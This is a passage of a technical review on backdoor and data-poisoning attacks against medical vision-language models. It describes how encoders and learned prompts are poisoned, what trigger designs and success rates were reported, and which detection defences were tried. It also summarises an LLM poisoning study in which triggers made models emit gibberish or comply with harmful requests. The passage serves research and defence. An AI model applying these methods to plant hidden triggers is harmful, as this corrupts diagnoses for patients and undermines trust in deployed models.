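Most of these models follow the design of CLIP, whose image encoder was used in the Poison-then-Hide experiments. During pretraining, the image and text encoders learn to turn a matching image and text into similar vectors, which are equal-length lists of numbers. Classification then takes four steps.

1. The image encoder turns the scan into a vector u.
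2. The developer puts each class name into a sentence, such as "A histopathology image of tumour", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector v.
3. The model computes how similar u is to each v:

   similarity = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction.
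4. The model predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the scan's.

This is called zero-shot classification because the developer needs no training images for the task. Its weakness is that accuracy depends on how the developer words the sentences. Prompt learning replaces the hand-written words with a few vectors p, which are placed in front of each class name and don't have to correspond to real words. The developer shows the model some labelled scans, measures the error and adjusts only p.

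Both encoders stay frozen, so a given scan always produces the same embedding u. Training moves only the class vectors, until each lies close to the embeddings of the scans in its class. No one can check the learned prompt by reading it.

### The MedCLIP pilot study

*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024; not the Poison-then-Hide team) attacked MedCLIP, an image-text model for chest X-rays. In its scenario, someone downloads the public model, alters it and uploads the altered version for others to use.

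MedCLIP makes better use of scarce data than ordinary CLIP training, which matches each image only with its own text. MedCLIP compares the diagnostic labels of every image and text in a batch, and pulls each image towards all the texts with similar labels, even if they describe other patients. A false label can therefore do more damage. If a triggered X-ray of a diseased lung is labelled "normal", training pulls it towards every text in the batch that describes a normal lung.

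The first part of the attack adds a trigger to some images, changes their labels to the target class and continues MedCLIP's usual training. The second part, which comes first when the two are combined, alters the encoder without any false labels. It makes this total small, with a weight on each term:

− similarity(new vector, old vector) for clean images + similarity(new vector, old vector) for triggered images

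Clean images thus keep their original vectors, while the vectors of triggered images move away from the originals. This step alone does not let an attacker choose the diagnosis, but it can make the diagnosis wrong. On a test set from MIMIC, a large public collection of chest X-rays with reports, the untouched MedCLIP was 55% accurate. The altered model was still about 54% accurate on clean images, but only 21% accurate on images with a patch and 13% on images with a frequency trigger like FIBA's.

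For comparison, the team adapted the attack from *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), which trains the image encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same vector as one chosen image of the target class. This attack also uses no false labels. The table shows attack success rates for two encoder designs on two public X-ray collections, COVIDX and RSNA. All the tests were zero-shot.

| Test images, trigger | Encoder | BadEncoder | False labels | False labels and altered encoder | Clean accuracy, combined attack |
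|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDX, patch | ResNet | 36.2% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 79.7% |
| COVIDX, patch | Transformer | 70.8% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 79.3% |
| COVIDX, frequency | ResNet | 100.0% | 91.0% | 99.3% | 73.5% |
| COVIDX, frequency | Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| RSNA, patch | ResNet | 57.3% | 50.8% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| RSNA, patch | Transformer | 43.2% | 34.4% | 47.3% | 75.5% |
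| RSNA, frequency | ResNet | 100.0% | 91.6% | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| RSNA, frequency | Transformer | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 72.4% |

The frequency trigger worked almost every time. The patch worked on COVIDX but probably did little on RSNA. The RSNA test set had 200 images with pneumonia and 200 without, so if the success rate counts all of them, a patch with no effect would score about 50%. Jin, Huang and colleagues attribute the weak result to how they hid the patches, as black squares in a dark corner of the X-ray.

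The study reports the share of data the attacker altered as 0.05% in its abstract, 0.5% in its results section and 5% in its conclusion. An appendix lists settings between 0.05 and 0.2, and the published procedure alters an image whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the setting. This would mean the frequency attacks altered 5% of the images and the patch attacks on COVIDX altered 20%. The abstract's figure of 0.05%, for which it claims a 99% success rate, is therefore probably too low by a factor of at least a hundred.

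It is also unclear whether MedCLIP's matching method amplifies false labels. The team found that the attack was weak with one image per batch and close to full strength with four. But with one image and one text, the training loss is zero whatever the label, so the model learns nothing. A better test would put the same false labels into ordinary paired training. Attacks on ordinary CLIP give little reason to think that ordinary training is safer. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data can give an almost perfect success rate.

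The results tables also have no row for an untouched MedCLIP. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the attack reduced accuracy on COVIDX and RSNA, or how the original model responds to the triggers. This response matters most for the frequency trigger, which changes the whole image and might push many X-rays into one class even in a model nobody had tampered with. Jia and colleagues included this control when they attacked CLIP. The untouched model assigned 2% of triggered traffic signs to the target class, but 54% of triggered house numbers, which it classified poorly even without the trigger.

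### Learning the prompt and the trigger together

Altering a whole encoder takes computing power and a fair amount of data. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can instead plant the backdoor through prompt learning, without changing the encoders. In its main example, a hospital sends a few labelled images to a service provider and receives a prompt for its task. A dishonest provider could return a poisoned prompt, or publish one for anyone to use.

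The trigger has two parts: faint noise across the whole image, written δ, and a small visible patch in the bottom-left corner. The patch is fixed, but the attacker learns the noise and the prompt in the same training run, by making this total small:

sum over clean images of loss(answer to x with prompt p, y) + sum over altered images of loss(answer to x + δ + patch with prompt p, t)

This attack uses the standard total poisoning loss but optimizes different values. The usual attack trains the network's weights to respond to a fixed trigger. Here the weights cannot change, so the attacker optimizes the trigger noise and the prompt instead. The noise changes the scan's vector and the prompt changes the class vectors, so training moves both to bring triggered scans closer to the target class. The prompt accounts for about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

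Hanif and colleagues tested the attack on four medical foundation models. MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays and reports, BioMedCLIP on 15 million medical images with captions, and PLIP and QuiltNet on pathology images. The researchers used 32 training images per class and a stated poisoning rate of 5%, and averaged the results over every possible target class.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *BAPLe++*. The table gives their results beside those of a simple BadNets-style patch, which they took from the 2024 study. Their success rate excludes images already in the target class.

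| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe prompt | Attack success, simple patch | Attack success, BAPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 51.0% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 37.3% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 28.4% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 94.2% | 99.9% |
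| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| PLIP | Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 60.1% | 98.2% |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 74.8% | 96.4% |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 62.3% | 96.8% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 51.8% | 82.0% |

The first three datasets are chest X-rays and the other three are pathology images. BAPLe's attack success rate was at least 82% in all twelve settings and above 95% in ten of them. Clean accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the unpoisoned prompt's or rose above it, except with MedCLIP on MIMIC, where it fell by 11 points.

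Some of these classifiers are too inaccurate to use. BioMedCLIP classified only 35% of MIMIC images correctly with a clean prompt, and neither X-ray model's accuracy was far above 60% on RSNA18 or MIMIC. The COVID and pathology results are better evidence about models a hospital might want.

The success rate for QuiltNet on DigestPath was also lower in the repeat, at 82.0% compared with the 94.8% that Hanif and colleagues had reported two years earlier. The two teams share several members, so the second study isn't an independent replication.

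Further tests used PLIP on Kather, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes. The trigger's patch alone succeeded 82.8% of the time, its noise alone 93.7%, and the two together 99.9%. Halving the usual limit on the noise reduced success to 86.7%, only slightly above the rate for the patch alone. The attack also needed enough examples, succeeding 0.8% of the time with two images per class and 93.8% with twelve. Lowering the stated poisoning rate from 5% to 3% reduced success only slightly, but at 1% the attack succeeded just 58.6% of the time.

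Hanif and colleagues describe the patch as natural-looking, like the marks often found on medical images. They do not report testing whether radiologists or pathologists would notice it.

### One patch, two models

The simple patch reached 97.5% on BioMedCLIP and 51.0% on MedCLIP with the same COVID images. How weak the second result is depends on which test images the 2024 study counted. COVIDX has two classes, with and without COVID-19, and the results are averages over both as targets. If the study counted every test image, a patch with no effect would score exactly 50%, so the attack on MedCLIP did almost nothing. If it left out images of the target class, the model's ordinary mistakes would produce a score of about 18% without a trigger, so the patch changed about a third of the predictions.

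The 2024 study doesn't specify whether its success rate counts images that already belong to the target class. Its result for two images per class suggests that it excludes them, because the model was still 90% accurate and a success rate of 0.8% would be hard to get if they counted. On BioMedCLIP, the patch changed roughly four in five predictions either way.

One explanation is that prompt learning can use only the traces of the patch already present in the encoder's features, as with Coduri's frozen encoders. BioMedCLIP may respond more strongly to small added marks because it learned from captioned figures, which often contain letters and arrows, but no one has tested this.

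Freezing the model did not consistently protect against the patch. When Hanif and colleagues fine-tuned all of BioMedCLIP on the same few COVID images, the patch succeeded 62.7% of the time, much less often than with prompt learning. On the Kather images, however, it succeeded 83.9% of the time with a fully fine-tuned QuiltNet and 15.1% with a learned prompt. Hanif and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit when they train on so few images. A developer cannot assume that because one model resists a patch, another will too.

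BAPLe removes most of this variation by computing the noise for the specific encoder. This makes the attack stronger, but as with Poison-then-Hide, the noise may be an adversarial pattern that would work without any tampering. The pattern in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* works even on images from datasets that were not used to design it.

Khan and colleagues do not report how often the trigger succeeds with an unpoisoned prompt, which would be the obvious control. They leave that entry blank and call the success rate undefined, although it could be measured by adding the trigger to scans classified with such a prompt. Their tests of DePLe, a repair method that learns a replacement prompt from clean images, provide a partial substitute. With DePLe, the trigger's success rate fell to 5% for MedCLIP on COVID, but only to 54% for BioMedCLIP on COVID and 67%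 for QuiltNet on Kather. The poisoned prompt therefore seems essential in the first case, while the trigger keeps much of its effect without it in the other two.

### Moving a poisoned prompt to another model

A hospital that downloads a shared prompt may use it with a different model from the one the attacker had. Khan and colleagues tested this by learning a prompt and trigger on one model, the source, and applying both unchanged to another, the target. They measured the loss of attack strength as

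BAD = success of an attack made on the target model − success of the attack moved from the source

The backdoor accuracy difference (BAD) is near 0 when the moved attack works about as well as one made for the target model. CAD is the same difference for clean accuracy, so a large CAD means that the moved prompt classifies ordinary scans badly.

Attacks made on MedCLIP were nearly as strong on BioMedCLIP, with a BAD below 0.1, but attacks made on BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two pathology models, the direction of transfer made little difference, but transfer was weakest on the Kather dataset and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was close to 0.

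The DigestPath result is less alarming than it looks because CAD was substantial. A hospital that tried the moved prompt on its own labelled slides would see poor accuracy and have good reason to reject it, even if it didn't suspect an attack. BAD is also measured relative to the target model's own attack, which achieved only 82% for QuiltNet on DigestPath.

The asymmetry on chest X-rays resembles the results for the simple patch. BioMedCLIP was easy to attack with a patch it had never seen, and MedCLIP was not, so a transferred attack should also work better on BioMedCLIP. The patch might account for part of the transfer. Khan and colleagues' formula for the transfer test includes only the noise, so it is unclear whether their images also had the patch.

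They conclude that poisoned prompts can spread between institutions through public repositories. Their results support this for some pairs of models, but don't separate the prompt's effect from the trigger's. If the noise is partly an adversarial pattern, it could mislead the second model even with a clean prompt. They also tested only two pairs, each with models for the same kind of image.

### When the encoder itself is altered

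In both BAPLe studies, the public encoder has not been tampered with, and the attacker runs the adaptation. The 2024 study also describes its attacker as someone who adds a few altered images to the training data, but the method requires more access than that. The noise and the prompt are updated together at every training step, so the attacker must control the prompt's training to compute the noise. An attacker who can only add images to a hospital's dataset is closer to the simple patch attack, whose success rate ranged from 15% to 100%. A hospital that learns its own prompt from its own images avoids the poisoned-prompt attack.

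Altering the encoder before release would be more serious, because prompt learning keeps the encoder frozen and so leaves the attacker's changes in place. If the encoder gives a triggered tumour slide and a normal slide the same vector, no prompt can separate them. This applies to any method that leaves the image encoder unchanged, but not to parameter-efficient methods that insert new parameters into it.

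Experiments on everyday images are consistent with the argument. Jia and colleagues altered CLIP's image encoder and trained new classifiers on its output for three tasks. The attack succeeded on at least 99.3% of triggered images in each task, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The attack also succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in zero-shot classification.

The MedCLIP pilot from 2024 is the closest medical equivalent. It altered a medical foundation model at the point of release, and its frequency trigger worked with BadEncoder's method alone, without false labels. However, the team measured attack success only on the altered model itself, not after another developer had adapted it by prompt learning or fine-tuning, as would normally happen before the model reached a clinic.

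No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have poisoned a medical image encoder before release and then attacked the classifiers that others build from it. In the closest recent work, Poison-then-Hide, Jin and colleagues altered general-purpose encoders, not medical ones. Their version of CLIP had already been fine-tuned as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so the experiment did not involve text descriptions or prompts.

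An attacker might also poison a medical foundation model's training data. At the 0.01% rate reported for general CLIP models, the attacker would have to poison 1,500 of BioMedCLIP's 15 million image-caption pairs. It is unknown whether such a small share would work on medical images. Hanif and colleagues considered these attacks impractical in medicine because they require a large dataset and a lot of computing power. This is true if the attacker has to train the model, but an attacker who only contributes images to a collection that somebody else trains on, such as the social media posts behind PLIP, would need neither.

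A backdoor can even enter this way by accident. Huang and colleagues found one in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, and a popular open-source CLIP model had learned it.

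## Whether small medical datasets raise the risk

Prompt attacks on medical foundation models worked with 32 training images per class, and a tampered teacher passed its backdoor to a pneumonia classifier fine-tuned on 1,800 chest X-rays. Results like these suggest that specialised models trained on few images are especially exposed. That claim has four parts, and some have much better support than others:

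- the attacker needs to alter fewer images
- short fine-tuning changes a tampered teacher less
- the developer has fewer clean images for checking or repairing the model
- the developer depends more on a teacher

### A fixed share or a fixed number

A small dataset saves the attacker work if a backdoor requires poisoning a certain share of the training images, but not if it requires a fixed number regardless of the dataset's size. The table compares a 5% share with a fixed count of 250 images.

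| Training images | Images to alter at 5% | Share of the dataset if 250 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | more than the whole dataset |
| 1,800 | 90 | 14% |
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.025% |

A small dataset is easier to poison if the attack depends on the share of images altered, since one person could alter the three scans needed by hand. If the attack depends on the number of altered images instead, a small dataset is harder to poison unnoticed. Suppose a reviewer checks scans at random and would recognise an altered one. With 250 altered images among 1,800, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one after checking 20 scans. With 250 among a million, the reviewer would have to check about 12,000 scans for the same chance. Faint triggers with plausible labels would defeat this kind of review, and a reviewer who finds a single false label may take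 it for an ordinary mistake.

Simple arithmetic shows why either answer could be right. Let k be the number of altered images and N the size of the dataset. During training, the model sees altered images this many times:

views of altered images = passes × k = steps × batch size × k / N

If a developer always makes five passes through the data, the model is shown 250 altered images a total of 1,250 times regardless of the dataset's size, so its exposure depends on the number of altered images. If a developer always trains for 1,000 steps with batches of 16, the model is shown 16,000 images in total, and its exposure depends on the share that are altered. With 250 altered images in the dataset, about 2,200 of those 16,000 would be altered if the dataset has 1,800 images, but only about four if it has a million. Real training falls somewhere between these cases. Developers often make many passes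 through a small dataset, which would let a small number of altered images have more effect, although showing a model 25 images fifty times may not affect it as much as showing it 1,250 different ones.

Most of the medical poisoning experiments cannot show whether small datasets raise the risk, because the researchers kept the dataset size fixed and chose in advance what share of the data to poison, usually between 5% and 40%.

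### Tracing the figure of 100 to 500 samples

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (JMIR, January 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system regardless of the size of its dataset. They combined findings from 41 security studies with eight hypothetical scenarios and ran no attacks themselves.

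Abtahi and colleagues cite five papers for the claim about 100 to 500 samples, none of them about medical images. Three are about language models. The other two, which they rely on for their imaging figures, are *BadNets* and a 2018 paper, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They cite *BadNets* for the claim that a network trained on 10,000 images and one trained on a million both need about 200 to 400 altered images. But *BadNets* used handwritten digits and traffic signs, and neither collection comes close to a million images. They cite the 2018 paper for success rates on vision transformers, a design introduced about two years later. Their table of attack results also refers to ten further studies in a supplement, so some support for the imaging figures may be there.

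The language-model figures are easier to trace. The table gives 250 to 500 samples for models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. These are the numbers from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but the row cites a different paper. The cited paper used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative, which may be where the lower end of the range comes from.

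The paper's radiology example is hypothetical too. In it, an insider adds about 250 altered images to a million-image training set, and a hospital network's model misses early lung cancers in some patient groups for years. Abtahi and colleagues say that their eight scenarios are not documented incidents. They rate their confidence as "medium" for five, including the radiology example, and "low" for three. They reserve "high" for scenarios that health care experiments directly support.

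They add that small datasets of 10,000 to 50,000 images "amplify vulnerability", which is hard to reconcile with their main claim. If an attack needs the same number of poisoned images whatever the size of the dataset, a small dataset doesn't reduce that number. They also suggest that a higher share of poisoned images helps an attacker evade statistical detection, but a higher share would normally make detection easier, as their own example of a shared training project shows. If 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, 250 altered images from one hospital make up 0.025% of the total but 1.25% of that hospital's contribution, so a check is more likely to catch them before the data are pooled.

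### What the language-model study found

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is a careful study, but it tested language models rather than imaging models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

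Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests are closer to what a medical developer does, because they start from a finished model and use 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. A formula they fitted to these results implies that an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 for 80% success and about 34 among 100,000, so the share needed falls from 3% to about 0.03%. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well.

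But the number of altered examples needed can vary with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In a test on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The models in the fine-tuning tests also saw each example only once, and by the arithmetic above, that is the case where success should depend on the number of altered examples rather than their share. A medical classifier that trains for dozens of passes on the same scans may behave differently.

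### How many altered images have been enough

The best evidence about images comes from models trained on captioned pictures. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added 300 poisoned examples to datasets of between 50,000 and 3 million, and the attack worked equally well at every size. With only 75 poisoned examples, it was weaker at 2 and 3 million. A large enough fixed number therefore works across this range, but the number needed seems to grow slowly with the dataset. The paper does not cover datasets below 50,000, and most medical datasets are smaller than that. Abtahi and colleagues cite it for a different point.

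Experiments on smaller datasets show that an attacker can succeed with fewer than 100 altered images. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) attacked a face recognition model with 30. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) altered 50 images in CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, after selecting ones that suited the attack. Hanif and colleagues reported that their prompt-learning attack had a success rate above 90% on colon tissue with 8 altered images. They give the poisoning rate as 5%, but 8 out of 288 is 2.8%.

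| Training images | Altered images | Share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 colon tissue images | 8 | 2.8% | over 90% |
| 4,921 faces | 30 | 0.61% | 95.4% |
| 50,000 everyday photographs | 50 | 0.1% | 91.8% |
| 3 million captioned pictures | 300 | 0.01% | same as with 50,000 |

From the first row to the last, the dataset grows about 10,000-fold, while the number of altered images grows about 40-fold. If this pattern is real, both simple rules are wrong. An attacker on a small dataset needs fewer images, but those images are a larger share of it and easier to find. The comparison is loose because the attacks, networks and triggers all differ, and none of the numbers is a proven minimum. The attacker in the first row also controlled the training and computed a trigger for the specific model, so eight images might not be enough for someone who can only slip scans into a hospital's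 archive.

### Whether short fine-tuning preserves a poisoned teacher

When the backdoor comes from the teacher, the clinical images may all be genuine, but the size of the dataset still matters because more images usually mean more training steps, and so more chances to overwrite the backdoor. In batches of 16, one pass through 1,800 images takes about 113 steps, while one through 302,000 takes about 18,900. Jin and colleagues derived a limit on how far fine-tuning can move a network, and that limit also grows with the number of steps. But the developer chooses the number of passes, so the number of images alone is a poor guide to how far the teacher has moved. For example, 168 passes through the small dataset would take about as many steps as one pass through the large one.

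There is some evidence that long training on clean data weakens backdoors. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, attack success fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a separate test on Pythia, another language model, they found that further clean training weakened a backdoor more gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data.

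The tests that Jin and colleagues ran on photographs of house numbers suggest the opposite. Their simulated developer always fine-tuned on about 600,000 images, while the attacker had between 3,000 and 73,000. The attack success rate was still 55.3% when the attacker had only 3,000 images, about 1/200 of the developer's data. With larger collections it was between 51.8% and 58.4%. These rates include images that already showed the target digit, so the flip rates would be somewhat lower.

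A backdoor can survive training on 600,000 clean images, so a large clean dataset may not protect the developer. One pass through that many images takes about 4,700 steps in batches of 128, the size Jin and colleagues used in a related test. However, they varied only the attacker's data and kept the developer's fixed, so the 600,000-image test does not show whether a small clean dataset would have left the backdoor stronger.

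It also suggests that a shortage of medical images would not stop an attacker, who altered only 150 pictures in the smallest case. That conclusion is tentative, because success fell to 38% when Jin and colleagues simulated the developer's fine-tuning on only a tenth of the standard house-number training set, about 7,300 images. It is hard to see why 3,000 images would give 55%, unless the 3,000-image limit applied to poisoning the teacher and not to the simulation.

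Jin and colleagues' results on other datasets do not suggest that smaller training sets are simply more vulnerable either. On ResNet-50, the older attacks Hibernated Backdoor and FAB worked much better on tumour patches than on satellite photographs, although the satellite training set has only 18,944 images and the tumour set appears to have 302,464. (The paper lists the larger figure beside another dataset, probably because a row has shifted.) The number of classes is a more likely explanation, since the tumour dataset has two and the satellite dataset has 45.

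### Whether clean images can repair the model

A larger clean dataset could help if it happened to contain the right images. Jin and colleagues tested this on satellite photographs by giving the developer clean, correctly labelled copies of the 919 pictures the attacker had poisoned. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the developer's data included none of these copies, and never when it included all 919. With all of them included, the student's accuracy on clean images was only about two percentage points lower.

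Partial overlap gave erratic results. With a quarter or a half of the copies, success averaged a little under 50%, but the 95% confidence intervals extended about 49 points either way, so the backdoor probably survived almost intact in some runs and disappeared in others. With three quarters of the copies, success averaged 7%.

This protection would be difficult to use on purpose, because a developer does not know which images an attacker has poisoned. It could arise by accident if both took their images from the same public collection, but a hospital that fine-tunes on its own private scans would not have it. The house-number test suggests that clean copies of the poisoned images also have to make up enough of the developer's data. The developer's 600,000 images in that test appear to have included the set from which the attacker drew, so they should have contained clean copies, but the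 attack still worked about half the time. Those copies made up at most 0.6% of the developer's images, compared with at least 5% (919 copies) in the satellite test.

The content of the clean examples may matter more than their number. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a backdoor that made it answer English questions in German. They then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the hidden behaviour. About 100 of these examples cut attack success to below 30%. A developer who knew roughly what a backdoor did might need very few images to weaken it. Developers usually don't know this, so they have to rely on general methods, many of which need clean images.

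Small datasets make ordinary checks less precise. If a model is 97% accurate, a test on 98 images has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 540 images. This makes it harder to judge a model's quality, but it matters less for finding a backdoor, which may not lower accuracy on clean images at all.

### Reliance on teachers

The strongest part of the claim is that small datasets push developers towards public teacher models. On the smallest task in Kršul and colleagues' experiments, a compact network was useless without pretraining. A developer with that few scans has little choice but to trust someone else's weights.

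Scarce data also affect how developers use a teacher. Hanif and colleagues note that prompt learning can match or exceed full fine-tuning when images are scarce, and *BAPLe++* describes it as particularly suited to tasks with few examples. A hospital with 64 labelled scans may therefore have good reason to choose prompt learning, even though it leaves the encoder frozen and so gives the hospital the least chance of overwriting a backdoor.

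This reliance increases how many classifiers one tampered teacher could affect. It does not make any particular teacher more likely to be malicious, and it is not limited to small datasets. Pretraining also helped on Kršul and colleagues' larger brain MRI set, and Abtahi and colleagues point out that hospitals that build their own models still depend on outside pretrained networks. Developers with a large medical dataset can train from scratch, but they avoid the risk from teachers only if they do so.

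### Experiments that vary the size of a medical dataset

The direct way to test the claim would be to fine-tune the same teacher on medical data, varying only the dataset size. No published study appears to have done this. In the closest test, Hanif and colleagues repeated their prompt attack on colon tissue images from nine classes, using different numbers of images per class. The third column shows what a 5% poisoning rate would mean at each size.

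| Images per class | Total images | 5% of the total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 36 | 1.8 | 53.5% |
| 8 | 72 | 3.6 | 61.3% |
| 12 | 108 | 5.4 | 93.8% |
| 16 | 144 | 7.2 | 88.7% |
| 32 | 288 | 14.4 | 99.9% |

The attack became stronger as the dataset grew, contrary to the claim that small datasets raise the risk. This is probably because the number of altered images grew too. In the smallest dataset, 5% is less than one image, so the attacker may have had nothing to train the trigger on. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of the number of altered images. The results also don't include the variation between runs, so the dip at 16 images per class may be due to chance. The experiment has little bearing on a hospital that fine-tunes a tampered teacher on its own scans, because here the attacker trains the prompt.

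The claim that small medical datasets raise the risk is so far an inference from other kinds of data and from how developers work. Camelyon17 is large enough to test it properly. Researchers could draw sets of 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 patches from it, and poison each set once with a fixed share of altered patches and once with a fixed number. To test a poisoned teacher, they would leave all the patches clean and compare students trained for the same number of passes through the data with students trained for the same number of steps. If the backdoor weakened only when the number of steps increased, developers with small datasets could get the same protection by training longer, up to the point of overfitting.

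## Tests of methods that detect or remove backdoors

A developer who suspects a backdoor rarely knows the trigger, the target class or how the attacker inserted it. Defences therefore look for side effects that backdoors tend to have. Depending on the defence, the developer needs the training images, the finished model, another model known to be clean, or only the incoming scan. Researchers have tested some of these defences on medical images, but most tests against tampered teacher models used aerial or everyday photographs.

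### Inspecting the training images

A network can label one chest X-ray "normal" because the lungs look healthy and another because there is a white square in the corner. The two images produce different activations, which are the numbers the network computes before it outputs a label. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods from 2018, look for this difference among training images that share a label.

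For each class, spectral signatures works in four steps.

1. Record the activations a of every training image with that label, usually from a layer near the end of the trained network.
2. Subtract the class average m from each.
3. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((a − m) · v)² and treat the highest scores as suspect.

If the altered images form a separate group, v points roughly from one group to the other. The average lies closer to the larger group, so images in the smaller group get higher scores.

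Activation clustering compresses the activations to about ten numbers per image, then splits the images in the class into two clusters. It always returns two clusters, even when every image is genuine, so the developer needs a rule for when to suspect poisoning.

Suresh Tamang's *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (September 2026) tested both methods on 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia, and on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. Tamang added a white square to some images, relabelled them (as "normal" in the X-ray set) and trained a small network from scratch. The backdoor worked on at least 98.9% of X-rays with the square. Clustering raised an alarm only if the smaller cluster held at most 35% of its class. A combined score averaged this alarm with each image's spectral rank within its class.

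The table gives averages over five runs. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks an altered image above a genuine one.

| Images | Poisoning rate | Altered share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Altered images flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
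| Photographs | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

On unaltered X-rays, clustering flagged no images in any of the five runs. On unaltered photographs, it flagged none in three runs but 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in the other two. Tamang found no explanation for the difference.

Spectral signatures did better on the X-rays than the table suggests. Tamang ranked images within each class, so some genuine pneumonia images got top ranks just for being the most unusual in their class. Under this rule, even a method that ranked every altered image above every genuine one in the "normal" class would have reached an AUROC of only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates, and spectral signatures scored almost the same. The combined score's advantage over spectral signatures therefore comes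 largely from the ranking rule. The study also does not show that combining the methods beats clustering alone.

Both methods failed on photographs at the highest poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The likely reason for the clustering failure is that half of the target class was altered, well above the 35% limit. Tamang leaves the spectral failure unexplained, but the scoring formula suggests a cause. If a share e of the class is altered and the two groups lie a distance D apart along v, the typical scores are:

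altered images: (1 − e)² · D²

genuine images: e² · D²

The altered images score almost seven times as high as the genuine ones at e = 0.28, but the scores are equal at e = 0.5, so the method cannot distinguish them.

Altered images make up a larger share of the target class when the target diagnosis is rare. If the attacker alters a share p of the whole dataset, and the target class originally made up a share q, then the altered share of the target class is e = p / (q + p). With eight equally common diagnoses and a poisoning rate of 10%, altered images make up 44% of the target class. If the target diagnosis originally accounts for only 5% of the dataset, the same poisoning rate makes altered images outnumber genuine ones two to one, and both methods could flag the genuine ones instead.

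The X-ray result also covers only an easy case. The images were 28 pixels wide, the trigger was a bright square covering about 1% of the image, and the network was trained without a teacher model. Tamang did not test hidden triggers such as FIBA's, or an attacker who knew about the detector.

Freezing the encoder makes data inspection much harder. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested clustering and spectral signatures on everyday photographs when only the last layers of a student model were trained and 20% of the target class was altered. Clustering found 72% of the images with a patch and none of those with a blended trigger. Spectral signatures found 50% of the patched images and 64% of the blended ones, but also flagged 37% of the genuine images in both cases. After the flagged images were removed and the model was retrained, the backdoor still worked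 39% to 82% of the time, depending on the method and trigger.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a frozen encoder does not learn to separate triggered images from clean ones, so the two stay mixed. In their tests, fine-tuning the whole network produced a clear boundary between the two groups. A developer with enough computing power could therefore fine-tune every layer once just to inspect the data, then discard that model. This does not help against a tampered teacher model when all the clinical images are genuine.

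### Repairing a poisoned prompt

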